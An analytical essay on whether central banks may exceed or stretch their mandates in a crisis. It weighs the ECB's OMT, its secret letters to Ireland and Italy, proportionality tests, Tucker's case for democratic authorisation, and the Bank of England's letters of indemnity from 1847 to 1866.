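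If the ECB buys bonds to repair the transmission of monetary policy, why should it stop when a government breaks its promises and transmission is presumably getting worse? A journalist put this question to Draghi, and the Bundesbank later put it to the court. Draghi answered that purchases without conditions would not work and that the ECB would lose its independence. That is a sensible reason for having conditions, but it doesn't fully answer the question. The conditions make the OMT look less like monetary financing, because the ECB won't fund a government that breaks its promises, but they also make it look less like pure monetary policy.

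Another journalist asked what gave Draghi the democratic authority to call the euro irreversible. He replied that he had promised only to act within the mandate and that fear of a break-up was unfounded. He also said that Article 123 of the treaty bans buying bonds from governments but not in the market, and that the ECB's statute lists market purchases among its tools. The OMT therefore also rests on a contested reading of a vague power, though its supporters would call it a new use of a clear one. German plaintiffs soon challenged the OMT in court in the Gauweiler case.

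### The Bundesbank's dissent

Draghi told reporters that one member of the Governing Council had voted against the OMT and left them to guess who. It was Weidmann, who had said in a July speech that unlimited bond purchases were incompatible with the central bank's mandate, MNI reported.

The Bundesbank doubted that anyone could separate unfounded fear from reasonable fear. Investors might charge Spain higher interest because they expected a panic or because they thought its reforms would stall, and estimates of how much each fear added to the rate varied widely between models. Draghi half conceded the point when he said that high rates partly reflected past policy mistakes. The Bundesbank was right about the difficulty of measurement, but its objection applies to nearly every decision by a lender of last resort. A central bank that followed it strictly could not act until the panic had already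 settled the question.

Weidmann's democratic objection is harder to answer. The OMT could spread losses among the taxpayers of different countries, and he held that only parliaments may do that. The rescue fund was created for this purpose and was controlled by governments answerable to their parliaments. Draghi could reply that the ECB would buy nothing unless those governments had first approved a programme. That gave them a say in whether purchases could begin, but the Governing Council alone would decide how much to buy, and therefore how much could be lost.

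The Bundesbank also argued that a central bank cannot guarantee that countries will stay in the euro, because voters and their representatives might one day choose to leave and the decision was theirs. This seems a fair objection to Draghi's word "irreversible", since no central banker can promise that. It has less force against the OMT itself, because no euro government had decided to leave by September 2012. Investors were betting that the euro would break up, and Draghi was defending the decision of elected governments to stay in it.

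Finally, the Bundesbank worried that the mandate would no longer limit the ECB. Almost anything a central bank does affects prices somehow, so if a plausible link to monetary policy is enough to make a measure legal, the limits rule out almost nothing. Independence then loses much of its justification, because voters agreed to it on the understanding that the limits would hold even under pressure. The Bundesbank also feared that a single precedent would tempt other governments to rely on the ECB.

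Weidmann did not believe that the financial system would have collapsed without the OMT. If he was right, the ECB gained much less by taking these risks than its defenders suppose.

### What elected leaders knew and accepted

Elected leaders were also involved. Reuters (2012) reported that the Spanish and Italian governments had sought ECB action for months before Draghi's speech. Jean-Claude Juncker, Luxembourg's prime minister and chair of the euro area's finance ministers, attended the meeting at which the Governing Council approved the OMT terms. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, apparently objected more to Weidmann's dissent than to the programme. Weidmann's interviewer told him that Schäuble had accused him of damaging the ECB's credibility by airing his views.

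Governments could also have challenged the programme but did not. Complainants before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court complained that their own government had failed to sue the ECB over the OMT. Leaders had a good reason not to object, because if the ECB calmed the markets, they would not have to ask their parliaments for larger rescue funds.

None of this amounts to authorisation. Högenauer and Howarth say the ECB gave itself the new role without consulting governments much. A minister who knows of a plan and does not object has not voted for it, and voters who dislike the result will struggle to hold that minister responsible.

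### The letters to Ireland, Italy and Spain

While helping governments borrow, the ECB also pressured them in private. Much of its leverage came from emergency liquidity assistance, which a country's central bank lends at its own risk to banks that have run out of the collateral the ECB normally accepts. The ECB's Governing Council can restrict these loans by a two-thirds vote if it finds that they interfere with the ECB's tasks.

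Irish banks depended heavily on central bank money in 2010. By November they had borrowed about €140 billion from the ECB and the Irish central bank, roughly 85 percent of Ireland's annual output and a quarter of the ECB's total lending, according to the ECB's *Irish letters* (2014). On Friday 19 November, Trichet wrote to the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan. In the text that The Irish Times printed, he says the Governing Council will authorise more emergency loans only if the Irish government commits itself in writing to four things:

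1. It must ask the other euro governments for financial support.
2. It must agree to budget cuts, structural reforms and a restructuring of the banks.
3. It must put new capital into the banks that need it, partly from its own cash reserves.
4. It must guarantee repayment of the emergency loans.

Trichet asked for a response before markets opened the following week. On Sunday Lenihan replied that the government had decided that day to apply for a rescue.

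The ECB (2014) denies that the letter pushed Ireland into the programme and blames the scale of the domestic crisis. Lenihan's reply partly supports this. He described a collapse of confidence in the banks and the state, and officials from the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were already working on a programme in Dublin. But he also wrote that Trichet's recent communications had informed the decision. Ireland would probably have needed a rescue anyway, but the letter took away most of the government's freedom to choose when to ask for one and to bargain over the terms.

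The letter stayed secret for four years. *The Irish Times* published it on 6 November 2014, and the ECB released it with three others that afternoon, as TheJournal.ie's *Take a bailout or we'll cut emergency funding* reports. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already asked the ECB to reconsider its refusal to release the letter.

In August 2011, as Italy's borrowing costs passed 6 percent, Trichet wrote to the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. Draghi, who then ran Italy's central bank and was about to succeed Trichet, also signed the letter. They asked Italy to balance its budget by 2013, a year earlier than planned. They also wanted changes to pensions, lower wages "if necessary" and the full liberalisation of local public services, according to Business Recorder's *Confidential ECB letter to Italy published in Italian press*. Blitz Quotidiano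 quotes their request that Berlusconi act by decree, which takes effect at once, and have parliament ratify the measures by the end of September.

The cabinet adopted a €65 billion package by decree on 13 August. Italians learned of the letter on 29 September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera published it. In an editorial there, Polito compared reading it to a slap in the face and objected to two unelected central bankers dictating a programme to a government. Another paper, l'Unità (2011), raised the possibility that Berlusconi himself had suggested the letter but did not establish whether he had. If he had, he was using the ECB as cover for measures he could not easily defend at home, and the Italian parliament was the main victim of both him and the ECB.

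Fontan says that Spain's government received a letter similar to Italy's, which former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero published in a memoir in 2013. Fontan also says that Trichet and Draghi demanded reforms in exchange for bond purchases. The Italian letter did not mention ECB help, though, as MNI (2011) noted when the letter appeared. The bargain was at most implicit, but it was easy to infer because the ECB began buying Italian and Spanish bonds within days. Fontan adds that the ECB held back in November, when Berlusconi wavered on the reforms, and resumed buying once he had announced his resignation. At the time the ECB published only weekly totals, so outsiders could not check which country's bonds it was buying.

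### Cyprus, Greece and the power to stop lending

In Cyprus the ECB made its ultimatum in public. In March 2013, two days after the Cypriot parliament rejected a levy on bank deposits, the Governing Council announced that emergency loans would continue at their current level only until the following Monday unless Cyprus agreed to a rescue programme. Cyprus agreed to one by that Monday.

In Greece the ECB froze emergency loans at their existing level instead of threatening to end them. In late June 2015 the Greek government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The ECB's Governing Council refused to raise the ceiling on the loans. The government then closed the banks and limited withdrawals from cash machines, and these restrictions were still in place when Greeks voted.

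The ECB has a serious defence. It may lend only to solvent banks, and the solvency of Greek and Cypriot banks depended heavily on whether their governments got a rescue. Unlimited loans to banks that were propping up a bankrupt state would have been indirect monetary financing. Yet, as Conti-Brown argued about Lehman, a bank's solvency in a panic can depend on what the central bank does, so the Governing Council was partly judging the effects of its own decision.

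### Why people who accept the OMT reject the letters

Many defenders of the OMT condemn the letters, as Schmidt does. Under the OMT, the ECB published its terms, offered them to any euro country that qualified and let each government decide whether to apply. Draghi said that governments, the Commission and the IMF would decide the precise conditions. With the letters, the ECB wrote the conditions itself and sent them privately to governments that could not easily refuse, so parliaments never saw the demands and could not contest them.

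Fontan thinks this contrast makes the OMT look better than it was. He says Draghi's promise came with the unspoken condition that countries do what the ECB asked, and that the public argued about whether bond-buying worked while ignoring the austerity attached to it. He is right that voters in a desperate country would have had little real choice under either arrangement. But under the OMT they would have known what their government had accepted and which other governments had demanded it.

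There was also some justification for secrecy at the time. If Trichet had announced publicly that Irish banks might lose their funding on Monday, he could have started the run he feared. That risk might justify silence for a weekend or even some months, but hardly for four years.

The demands in the Irish letter fall under two of the meanings of "beyond its mandate". Requiring capital and guarantees for the banks was a new use of a clear power, because the ECB's rules required it to check that the banks it lent to were solvent. Making the government request a rescue and cut its budget rests at best on a contested reading of the mandate, since the ECB was using its power over banks to decide matters that belonged to the Irish parliament. The Italian and Spanish letters come closest to action with no legal basis. Nothing in the treaty lets central bankers set a country's labour law or tell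 its prime minister to legislate by decree. The ECB's defenders can say that Trichet and Draghi only gave advice, which central bankers may do, but Berlusconi had reason to think that Italy would lose the ECB's support if he ignored it.

The ultimatums to Cyprus and Greece were among the ECB's more clearly legal actions. Its statute lets the Governing Council restrict emergency loans, and the Council did so openly, though the restrictions were large enough to shut down a country's banks.

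## The view that good results can justify unauthorised or doubtful action

Some scholars think that a public body may be right to exceed its powers, or to act when the limits of those powers are unclear, if doing so averts a disaster. In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned travellers to avoid areas affected by SARS, a new and deadly lung disease. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, notes that neither law nor a vote of the WHO's members had authorised these warnings, which overrode the sovereign rights of China and Canada. The disease stopped spreading within months of its discovery, and most governments judged the intervention a success.

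On this view, limits on power exist to protect people, and obeying those limits strictly in an extreme case can defeat that purpose. Officials who obey them and let a disaster happen have also made a decision, and the people who suffer from it never agreed to it. The argument is strongest for international bodies, because governments give them narrow mandates and can usually widen them only by broad agreement, which takes years. In 2012, for example, no parliament had authorised the ECB either to promise unlimited bond purchases or to let the euro collapse.

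### Kreuder-Sonnen's proportionality test

Few people believe that any good result excuses any act. Kreuder-Sonnen sets a stricter standard, which he calls proportionality. It comes down to three questions:

1. Was the measure necessary? The danger must have been grave, and no less costly measure could have averted it.
2. Did it work?
3. Did the benefits outweigh the costs? The costs that concern him most are lost democratic control, weakened legal limits and infringed rights.

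In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, a summary of his book published by E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen uses these questions mainly to explain which emergency powers last. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to change its laws against terrorism and blacklisted suspects with no way to appeal. Governments largely came to accept the Council's power to order changes in their laws, but the blacklist harmed identifiable people, and as the sense of crisis faded, courts and campaigners forced the Council to soften it. Winning such an argument doesn't prove that a measure was proportionate. But Kreuder-Sonnen also treats proportionality as a standard of legitimacy, and by that standard he rates the WHO's travel warnings above the austerity that the Commission, the ECB and the IMF demanded of indebted euro countries.

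### The test applied to the OMT

Weidmann's alternative to the OMT was the euro governments' own rescue fund. Its permanent version, which opened in October 2012, could lend at most €500 billion, while Italy alone owed about €2 trillion. The fund could therefore promise only limited support, which might not have ended the panic. If the euro was in real danger, a promise of unlimited support was probably necessary, and only the ECB could make one.

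Weidmann doubted that the danger was so great. A critic could also say that governments had partly caused the emergency, because they had had more than two years after the first Greek rescue to ask their parliaments for a bigger fund. Defenders can reply that the ECB could not make them ask, and that refusing to act would have punished Spanish and Italian workers for their leaders' delay.

Schmidt credits Draghi's speech with stopping the attacks on government bonds. It is harder to establish how much of the fall in borrowing costs he caused and who gained from it.

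The OMT took away nobody's individual rights, and no country had to apply for it. Taxpayers lost nothing, though the ECB couldn't be sure of that when it promised unlimited purchases. The OMT also weakened the treaty's limits, and lower interest rates in Spain did nothing to repair that damage. Kreuder-Sonnen says the ECB made itself lender of last resort to governments, a role that the treaties "rather explicitly" denied it. He calls such a sudden expansion of power an "authority leap", to distinguish it from the slow growth of bureaucracies.

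Anyone who thinks the euro was close to breaking up will probably conclude that the OMT passes the test, while those who share Weidmann's estimate of the danger will reject it at the first question. The test cannot settle their disagreement, which is mostly about what would have happened without the programme.

### Schmidt's two verdicts on the ECB

Schmidt applies the same standard to all the steps by which the ECB widened its mandate. One could argue, she writes, that saving the euro and helping the EU's economy slowly improve "overrides any concerns regarding throughput legitimacy". This is a concession, because she holds that in ordinary times bad procedure can undo the legitimacy gained from good results. The political theorist Jonathan White refuses to make this concession because he thinks emergency rule damages democracy whatever it achieves.

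She does not extend the concession to the ECB's secret letters, though she acknowledges that some might defend them as necessary to save the euro. The letters and the OMT shared that aim, but they deserve different verdicts because the letters were disproportionate. The Irish government would probably have needed a rescue anyway, so the letter to Lenihan added little benefit. In Italy's case, the ECB could have done less harm by stating its conditions publicly, as it did a year later with the OMT. The letters also interfered much more than the OMT in decisions that belong to elected governments and parliaments.

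Schmidt also distinguishes the fast-burning phase of a crisis, when officials must decide quickly to avoid disaster, from the slow-burning phase, when the crisis continues but disaster is no longer imminent and they have time to reconsider. During the slow phase of the euro crisis, governments gradually softened the austerity rules they had imposed, which had produced poor results. The ECB kept its wider powers and added to them, with quantitative easing in 2015 and still larger purchases during the pandemic. Schmidt treats this as a success for the ECB, which had persuaded most people that its actions were legitimate. By her own distinction, though, the 2015 programme needed a better democratic justification than the OMT, because there was more time to seek one.

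In her later work, Schmidt (2024) says explicitly that good results can make up for missing participation and accountability only while the emergency lasts. *Power and Legitimacy During Emergency Politics* examines European responses to Covid-19 with a "democratic audit", a set of standards by which citizens can judge those who govern them. The standards include keeping the legislature debating throughout the emergency, being open about what the government is doing, restricting rights no more than necessary, and returning to normal as soon as possible. She finds that European authorities met most of them. The OMT would do well on openness, because the ECB published its terms, but less well on returning to normal, because the ECB set no date for it to lapse.

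### Posner and Vermeule on who restrains the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend broad executive power in a crisis for a different reason. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that the law does little to restrain a president in an emergency, whether or not the president's measures succeed. Legislators know less than the executive, act more slowly and don't want voters to blame them for blocking a rescue, so they hand over broad powers. Judges also lack information and fear striking down a measure the country turns out to need, so they defer until the danger has passed. Politics restrains the president instead, because a president needs public support and has to think about elections.

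The events of autumn 2008 fit much of this account. The House of Representatives rejected the Treasury's $700 billion plan to support the banks, share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version. European judges were under similar pressure. In 2012, during the euro crisis, an Irish member of parliament challenged the euro governments' rescue fund, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it. Kreuder-Sonnen considers the ruling a case of deference.

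Courts and legislatures often defer in an emergency, but officials cannot count on it. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress refused that, released the money in stages and created new bodies to oversee it. In 2008, seven years after the September 11 attacks, the Court of Justice struck down the EU measures that carried out the UN's terrorism blacklist. German courts moved faster during the pandemic. In a collection of short essays by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, Astrid Séville notes that they sometimes ruled against restrictions while the emergency continued.

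Central bankers face no election, so political restraint on them can come mainly through elected governments. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in the same collection, finds that euro governments followed their own voters fairly closely. In a survey in early 2012, 61 percent of Germans opposed rescue payments to over-indebted EU countries and 28 percent supported them. Angela Merkel's government agreed to such payments only on strict conditions. But he acknowledges that creditor governments may have welcomed the OMT partly because it moved responsibility to the ECB and spared them an argument at home. If so, the ECB's help weakened the restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on.

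Posner later argued in *Last Resort* (2018) that the Fed needs broader legal powers to handle a crisis. Even a law that hardly restrains anyone can be worth rewriting, because legal doubts can delay a rescue or push officials into awkward arrangements such as Maiden Lane, and a promise calms investors less if they think a court might cancel it. Broader powers would also let Congress decide in advance what to permit. Sceptics can answer that officials will stretch these powers too, as they did the narrower ones.

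### Who decides whether the result was good

Schmidt reports that Kreuder-Sonnen worries about who should apply his test. The winners, the losers and independent observers may reach different verdicts, and the winners often have the power to impose theirs. A Spanish firm that could borrow again in 2013 and a German taxpayer who backed the ECB's promise could reasonably disagree about whether the risk was worth taking.

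Independent observers also have to choose what to measure. Schmidt cites the steep fall in public trust in the EU as evidence that national leaders handled the euro crisis badly, but she rates the ECB highly because the euro survived. The ECB is part of the EU, and the polls that recorded the fall in trust covered the same years as its actions. If she had applied either measure to both, her verdicts might have been closer.

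In her later paper, Schmidt leaves the decision to citizens, which is attractive in a democracy. But citizens learn about emergency measures largely from the officials who took them, and Schmidt accepts that citizens' verdict depends a good deal on how persuasive those officials are. Citizens also cannot see what would have happened without the measures, because a successful rescue prevents the harm that would have been the best evidence that it was needed.

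Defenders can reply that debtor and creditor governments both backed the OMT. Koenig-Archibugi, drawing on Kreuder-Sonnen's book, notes this and adds that the parliamentarians who opposed it represented a small share of voters. That makes it hard to dismiss the favourable verdict as merely the winners' opinion. The secret letters can't be defended this way, because citizens had not seen them and so could not judge them.

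### Acting before the result is known

When Draghi spoke in London, he could not know that investors would believe him. If only the result can justify a decision, his promise was neither right nor wrong when he made it and became right over the following weeks. This standard cannot help an official decide what to do, because the result is not yet known.

Defenders can answer that we should judge officials by what they had good reason to expect. Draghi knew that the ECB could create as many euros as it had promised to spend, and he had a plausible explanation of why a believable promise would end the panic. This is a good reply, but it changes the view to one in which sound judgement justifies the decision and the result is only evidence of that judgement.

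The difference matters because reckless people are sometimes lucky. Suppose a crisis will do 100 units of damage to a country if nobody acts. One official has a plan that prevents all of it nine times in ten and adds 20 units when it fails. On average, this plan reduces the damage by 88 units (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88). A second official's plan prevents all the damage one time in ten and adds 50 units when it fails, so on average it increases the damage by 35 units (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35). If both plans work, anyone who judges only by results must praise both officials equally.

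Kreuder-Sonnen's test rules out some of these gamblers, depending on how one reads it. Schmidt summarises it as accepting a measure because it was necessary or because it worked, and the second official passes that version. In E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen requires an emergency measure to be both necessary and effective, which rules out the gamble if a safer plan was available. But suppose the second plan was the only one anybody had. Nothing less harmful could have averted the loss, the plan worked, and the benefit exceeded the harm. The official then passes all three parts of the test, even though doing nothing was the better choice. To exclude this case, we have to consider the odds at the time of the decision.

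People find it hard to judge a decision by what was known at the time once they know how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a doctor's decision more highly when told that the patient had survived, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Judging by results can also reward boldness for its own sake. By that standard, the ECB's more cautious first bond-buying programme was less justified than the OMT.

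A defender might still say that the public rarely learns the odds and has to judge by results. Doing so is reasonable for an institution with a long record, but the OMT is a single success, which is weak evidence of whether the next gamble will be sensible.

### One act and a standing power

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that proportionality can justify only measures that really are exceptional, and that a permanent power needs some form of democratic approval. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire has probably done the right thing, but that doesn't entitle them to a key. Völkerrechtsblog's *Why proportionality struggles when it comes to power* (2015), published shortly before the Court of Justice ruled on the OMT, warned against relying too heavily on proportionality in disputes over which body holds a power. For example, even a modest, carefully designed tax is unlawful if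 the body that imposes it has no power to tax.

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, a process known as normalisation. Officials get used to them and often hold the information about whether the danger has passed. In international bodies, reversing a measure can require nearly every government to agree. A few governments that benefit from the measure can then keep it in place, so another government's failure to object is weak evidence that it consents.

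The WHO's members responded in 2005 by voting to revise its rules so that its director-general, advised by a committee, could declare an international health emergency and recommend measures. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks some members agreed grudgingly, because the SARS intervention had already changed what was possible. After the later swine flu pandemic, complaints about the WHO's conduct led to new restrictions on it.

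Euro governments never did the same for the OMT. They had shown that the treaty could be amended when they agreed an amendment in 2011 to allow a permanent rescue fund. Defenders would say that the treaty already permitted the OMT, and that asking for an amendment might have suggested to investors that the promise was unlawful. The concern about investors was a good reason not to ask in September 2012, but a much weaker one years later.

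Legislators could instead write emergency powers into law before the next crisis. Fernández Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, argues that the EU's lack of an emergency framework encourages "creative institutional practices" and proposes regulating these powers. Markus Patberg, in the collection by Heupel and colleagues, sees the appeal of rules that courts could enforce but doubts that judges would enforce them during a crisis. He also points out that such rules can authorise a narrow measure, such as a curfew, more easily than the open-ended creation of new institutions, which is what European governments mostly did in the euro crisis.

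## The view that only elected politicians may authorise going further

Paul Tucker wants legislators to decide before an emergency who will hold emergency powers. He accepts that central banks will sometimes have to do things nobody foresaw. But he thinks central bankers must not widen their own powers, even to prevent a disaster, because voters cannot remove one who gets it wrong.

### When and how to hand over power

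This rule follows from his account of why unelected officials may hold power at all. Tucker (2015), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, sets four conditions for giving a task to an independent agency:

1. The public has broadly settled what it wants.
2. Legislators can state the aim reasonably clearly.
3. Handing over the task would do a lot to solve a problem of credible commitment.
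4. The agency would not have to make first-order distributional choices, meaning big decisions about who gains and who loses.

Elected legislators judge, after public debate, whether a task qualifies. Setting interest rates is the standard example of a task that does. Higher rates hurt borrowers and help savers, but legislators broadly foresaw this, and the central bank doesn't raise rates in order to help savers. Tax and social security fail the fourth condition, according to Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018), a talk on his book of the same name. The people who lose from such decisions need a representative, and they have none when central bankers meet.

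Emergency lending can also fail the fourth condition. Suppose a bank owes 40 to lenders who can demand their money today and 60 to lenders who have to wait. Its assets are worth 80, and half of that is government bonds. If the bank closes now, every lender gets back 80 percent, so those who have to wait recover 48. If the central bank instead lends it 40 against the government bonds, the short-term lenders are repaid in full. The bank is still insolvent and fails a week later. The central bank keeps the bonds and loses nothing, but the remaining lenders have only 40 to share and are 8 worse off. In the discussion printed with the published version of *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment?* (2016), Tucker uses a case like this to argue that good collateral is not enough and that the borrower must also be sound.

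He has a similar worry about quantitative easing. The law barred the Fed from buying private loans but let it buy mortgage bonds guaranteed by the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its purchases therefore made credit cheaper for home buyers but not for firms, and he considers this close to the kind of choice that legislators should make.

If a task meets the four conditions, Tucker adds five design rules for how to hand it over:

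1. Legislators clearly set the agency's purposes, aims and powers.
2. Legislators set most of its decision-making procedures.
3. The agency publishes the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion.
4. The agency is open enough for people to judge how well it has done its job and, separately, how well politicians designed the job.
5. Everyone knows in advance what happens when the agency reaches the limits of its powers but could do more to avert or contain a crisis.

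The Fed did poorly by these rules in 2008. Congress had never given it a general aim of keeping the financial system stable, only aims attached to particular powers. Central banks had also published much less about how they would lend in a panic than about how they set interest rates.

### At the limits of the mandate

The fifth rule deals with cases the writers did not imagine, which will eventually arise under any set of instructions. Suppose the law lets a central bank lend only to ordinary banks, and a panic hits money market funds. Legislators could have banned lending to the funds outright, allowed it once a stated trigger was met, or named a person who could lift the ban. Tucker would accept any of these if legislators had chosen it openly. He objects to leaving the question unanswered, because the central bankers will then answer it themselves during the crisis.

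In his 2018 talk, Tucker says that a central bank that has reached the legal limit of its powers might get a temporary, formal extension from elected politicians. If it has the legal power to act, but would be using that power in a way that neither the public nor legislators had remotely contemplated, it should consult elected politicians first. He says the ECB should have done so. His standard is stricter than the law because it also covers new uses of powers that a central bank clearly has.

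Britain already has a procedure of this kind. The Bank of England needs permission from the chancellor of the exchequer, the elected minister in charge of the Treasury, to go beyond its published framework for emergency lending. The Bank would rather not have to ask, so it has a reason to make the framework as complete as it can. Since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval for its emergency lending programmes. This requirement bothers Tucker less than it bothers some others.

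Critics of such arrangements fear that a central bank that asks permission will end up taking orders. Tucker cites quantitative easing as evidence against this. When the Bank of England began buying bonds, it asked the government to cover any losses and to promise publicly not to change its borrowing strategy. The government agreed to both, and the Bank's committee still decided how much to buy and when. The Fed, by contrast, avoided coordinating with the US Treasury in order to protect its independence. The Treasury then began borrowing for longer periods, which put more long-term bonds on the market while the Fed was trying to remove them. Tucker concludes that asking is safe as long as the central bank remains the one that proposes new measures. But the British government wanted the purchases to succeed, so this case is little evidence of what happens when ministers and central bankers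 disagree.

### The Hamiltonian Objection

Tucker names the most serious objection to his view after Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary and an advocate of energetic government. According to this objection, people in power should do everything they can to protect the public. If a crisis threatens to break up society, Congress is too gridlocked to delegate powers in advance or decide in time, and only the central bank can stop the crisis, then surely the central bank should do so.

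He adds two complications. If members of Congress oppose a rescue in public but signal in private that they want it, they have arguably given up the right to complain. A rescue could also leave the country less protected in the next crisis if Congress is likely to retaliate by cutting the central bank's powers.

In each case, he answers that if the legislature cannot or will not act, the choice belongs to the elected executive, such as a president or prime minister. He thinks central bankers should be in the same position as generals, who may draw up plans and give advice but leave the big decisions about war to elected leaders. He draws on the political theorist Nomi Lazar, who argues that ordinary principles still apply in an emergency. Some crises last for years and small ones recur regularly, and an elected leader who takes extraordinary measures still has to face the voters, unlike a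 central banker.

In an extract from his book, Tucker also rejects a more ambitious version of the objection, which holds that central bankers owe their highest duty to financial stability because democracy cannot survive without it. He compares officials who believed this to medieval priests who thought they answered only to God or the Pope and were therefore beyond any government's control.

Tucker's reply makes somebody answerable to voters, but it doesn't always make the action legal. An American president cannot give the Fed a power that Congress has withheld, so an unlawful loan is still unlawful if the president approves it. Tucker himself says that if Congress has deliberately kept emergency powers from the executive, Congress must decide during the crisis. But the objection he is answering began with a Congress that could not decide.

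Politicians may also prefer not to be asked for authorisation. Tucker insists that central bankers must do everything they can within their mandates, even when a government is not doing its share, because holding back to pressure the government into acting would mean setting aside the law. Politicians know this and can leave unpopular work to the central bank. A minister who expects central bankers to interpret their mandate to cover a rescue has no reason to authorise one. The rule therefore depends on central bankers who are willing to stop at the limit of their mandate and ask publicly, so that a refusal is politically damaging for the minister too.

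### "We seem to be stuck"

Tucker then considers a harder case, in which the president wants the central bank to act but approving the action openly would defeat its purpose. He does not say why, but an announcement might reveal which bank was in trouble and start a run on it. He points out that the American constitution gives a president much clearer authority over the armed forces than over the economy. He also supposes that if nobody acts, the crisis could lead to civil conflict that threatens democracy. He asks whether the central bank should then do what it thinks right, perhaps with the president's private support.

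He finds no clear duty that settles the question, and he doesn't think adding up costs and benefits can settle it either, because the value of democratic decision-making is one of the things at stake. He is tempted to hope for virtuous central bankers who will weigh everything properly, but he calls that hope "precarious" and admits that "we seem to be stuck."

He advises legislators to minimise the situations that neither a contingency plan nor a democratic procedure covers. A plan covers only crises that somebody has experienced, witnessed or imagined, but a procedure naming who decides can also handle surprises. The procedure fails when the person it names can't be reached, refuses to answer or, as in his hardest case, can't approve the measure openly.

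Some of the remaining cases may be less hard than he suggests. In the autumn of 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent up to £61.6 billion to two large banks, HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland. The Treasury knew about the loans and guaranteed part of them, and the Bank disclosed them a year later. So an elected minister can approve a measure in private and answer for it once the danger has passed. Tucker himself allows central banks to delay disclosure when disclosing early would do harm. Private approval with a fixed date for disclosure would work quite well for a bank run. It would not help if the president's approval had to stay secret because Congress or the public would otherwise stop the measure, since the secrecy would then bypass democratic control.

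The economist John Cochrane, who commented on the paper at the conference where Tucker presented it, doubts that planning would work. In *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment?* he argues that officials who have the power to rescue a firm will always use it, whatever they promised beforehand. He compares them to a father whose rule is that dinner comes first, but who is holding an ice cream in front of a hungry three-year-old. Because investors expect to be rescued, they lend carelessly and make the next crisis worse. Cochrane wants laws that make rescues impossible. He would prefer still more that banks fund risky loans with shareholders' money and long-term debt, which would prevent runs.

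Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor in 2008, gave the conference some evidence for Cochrane's view of officials. He recalled that officials were ready to rescue every firm they could, and that if they had found a credible story in which Lehman had enough assets, "they would have told the story". This supports the claim that the collateral test stopped them from rescuing Lehman, contrary to what Laurence Ball concluded from the documents. It also suggests that they treated the law as a requirement to satisfy rather than as guidance on what to do.

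Tucker identifies a weakness in Cochrane's alternative. Banking tends to reappear in new legal forms, so a ban on fragile funding would have to cover almost all short-term debt. The state might then come under pressure to supply the missing credit itself. An absolute ban on rescues is also hard to believe in, because a frightened legislature can repeal it.

The greater problem with planning ahead is getting someone to do it. Tucker says that most effort has gone into central banks' everyday powers, less into their crisis powers, and almost none into whether the elected executive may extend those powers during a crisis. He also doubts that Congress would pass the clear laws he wants. The ECB doesn't even have an obvious elected politician to ask for authorisation. In the extract from his book, Tucker says Draghi's burden was to serve something less than a full democratic state, which lacked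 the powers to save itself. Seventeen governments shared the euro in 2012, and consulting all of them on an unlimited promise would have been slow and probably public.

### Three letters to the Bank of England

In the nineteenth century, British ministers found a way to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 allowed the Bank to issue roughly £14 million in notes against government debt and other securities, and required it to hold gold or silver for every note beyond that. The limit was meant to prevent inflation, but it made panics worse. Suppose the Bank could issue £24 million in notes and the public already held £20 million, leaving only £4 million to lend. If frightened firms wanted £6 million, some would get nothing, so every firm would hurry to borrow before the notes ran out, even those that didn't need the money yet.

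Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister who got the Act passed, had decided against an emergency exception. He wrote privately that if a crisis required someone to take a grave responsibility, he expected men would be willing to take it.

Three years later, on 25 October 1847, the prime minister, Lord John Russell, and the chancellor, Sir Charles Wood, wrote to the Bank recommending that it lend more freely, at an interest rate of at least 8 percent. They promised that if this took the Bank over the limit, they would ask Parliament for an indemnity, an act protecting it from the legal consequences. Their successors sent similar letters on 12 November 1857 and 11 May 1866, the last a day after the collapse of Overend Gurney, a large dealer in commercial bills. According to Tucker, the Bank sent people to examine the firm, heard that it was unsound, let it fail and then lent to the rest of the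 market.

| Letter | Did the Bank break the limit? | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1847 | No | Nothing to indemnify |
| November 1857 | Yes: it issued £2 million in notes above the limit, less than half of which reached the public | Passed an indemnity act in December |
| May 1866 | No | Nothing to indemnify |

In 1847 and 1866 the panic eased once merchants knew that the notes would not run out, and the Bank never had to exceed its limit on issuing them. The OMT also worked in 2012 without being used. In 1857 the Bank did exceed the limit, and an act that December indemnified it, confirmed the notes it had already issued and let it stay above the limit for a short time.

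The letters come close to what Tucker asks for. The politicians who signed them answered to Parliament, and the high interest rate discouraged firms from borrowing more than they needed. The letters had to be public because they could calm only people who knew about them, unlike in Tucker's hardest case, where publicity defeats the purpose. Central banks often stop panics by making promises, so open approval will probably help them more often than it hurts.

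But ministers had no power to suspend an act of Parliament. They could only say how they intended to use their influence in Parliament, and in 1857 the Bank was breaking the law until Parliament passed the indemnity. The approval was also less democratic than it looks today, because most adults could not vote, and by 1866 Russell, prime minister again, sat in the unelected House of Lords.

Parliament waited until 1928, 81 years after the first letter, to give the Treasury a standing power to let the Bank exceed the limit, even though everyone could see the need for it. The Treasury had to inform both Houses, and no extension could last more than two years without Parliament's agreement. Tucker recommends this kind of provision. Until then, bankers who remembered 1847 could guess that another letter would come. If Cochrane is right, that expectation would have encouraged them to take more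 risks, and leaving the exception out of the statute did little to prevent this.

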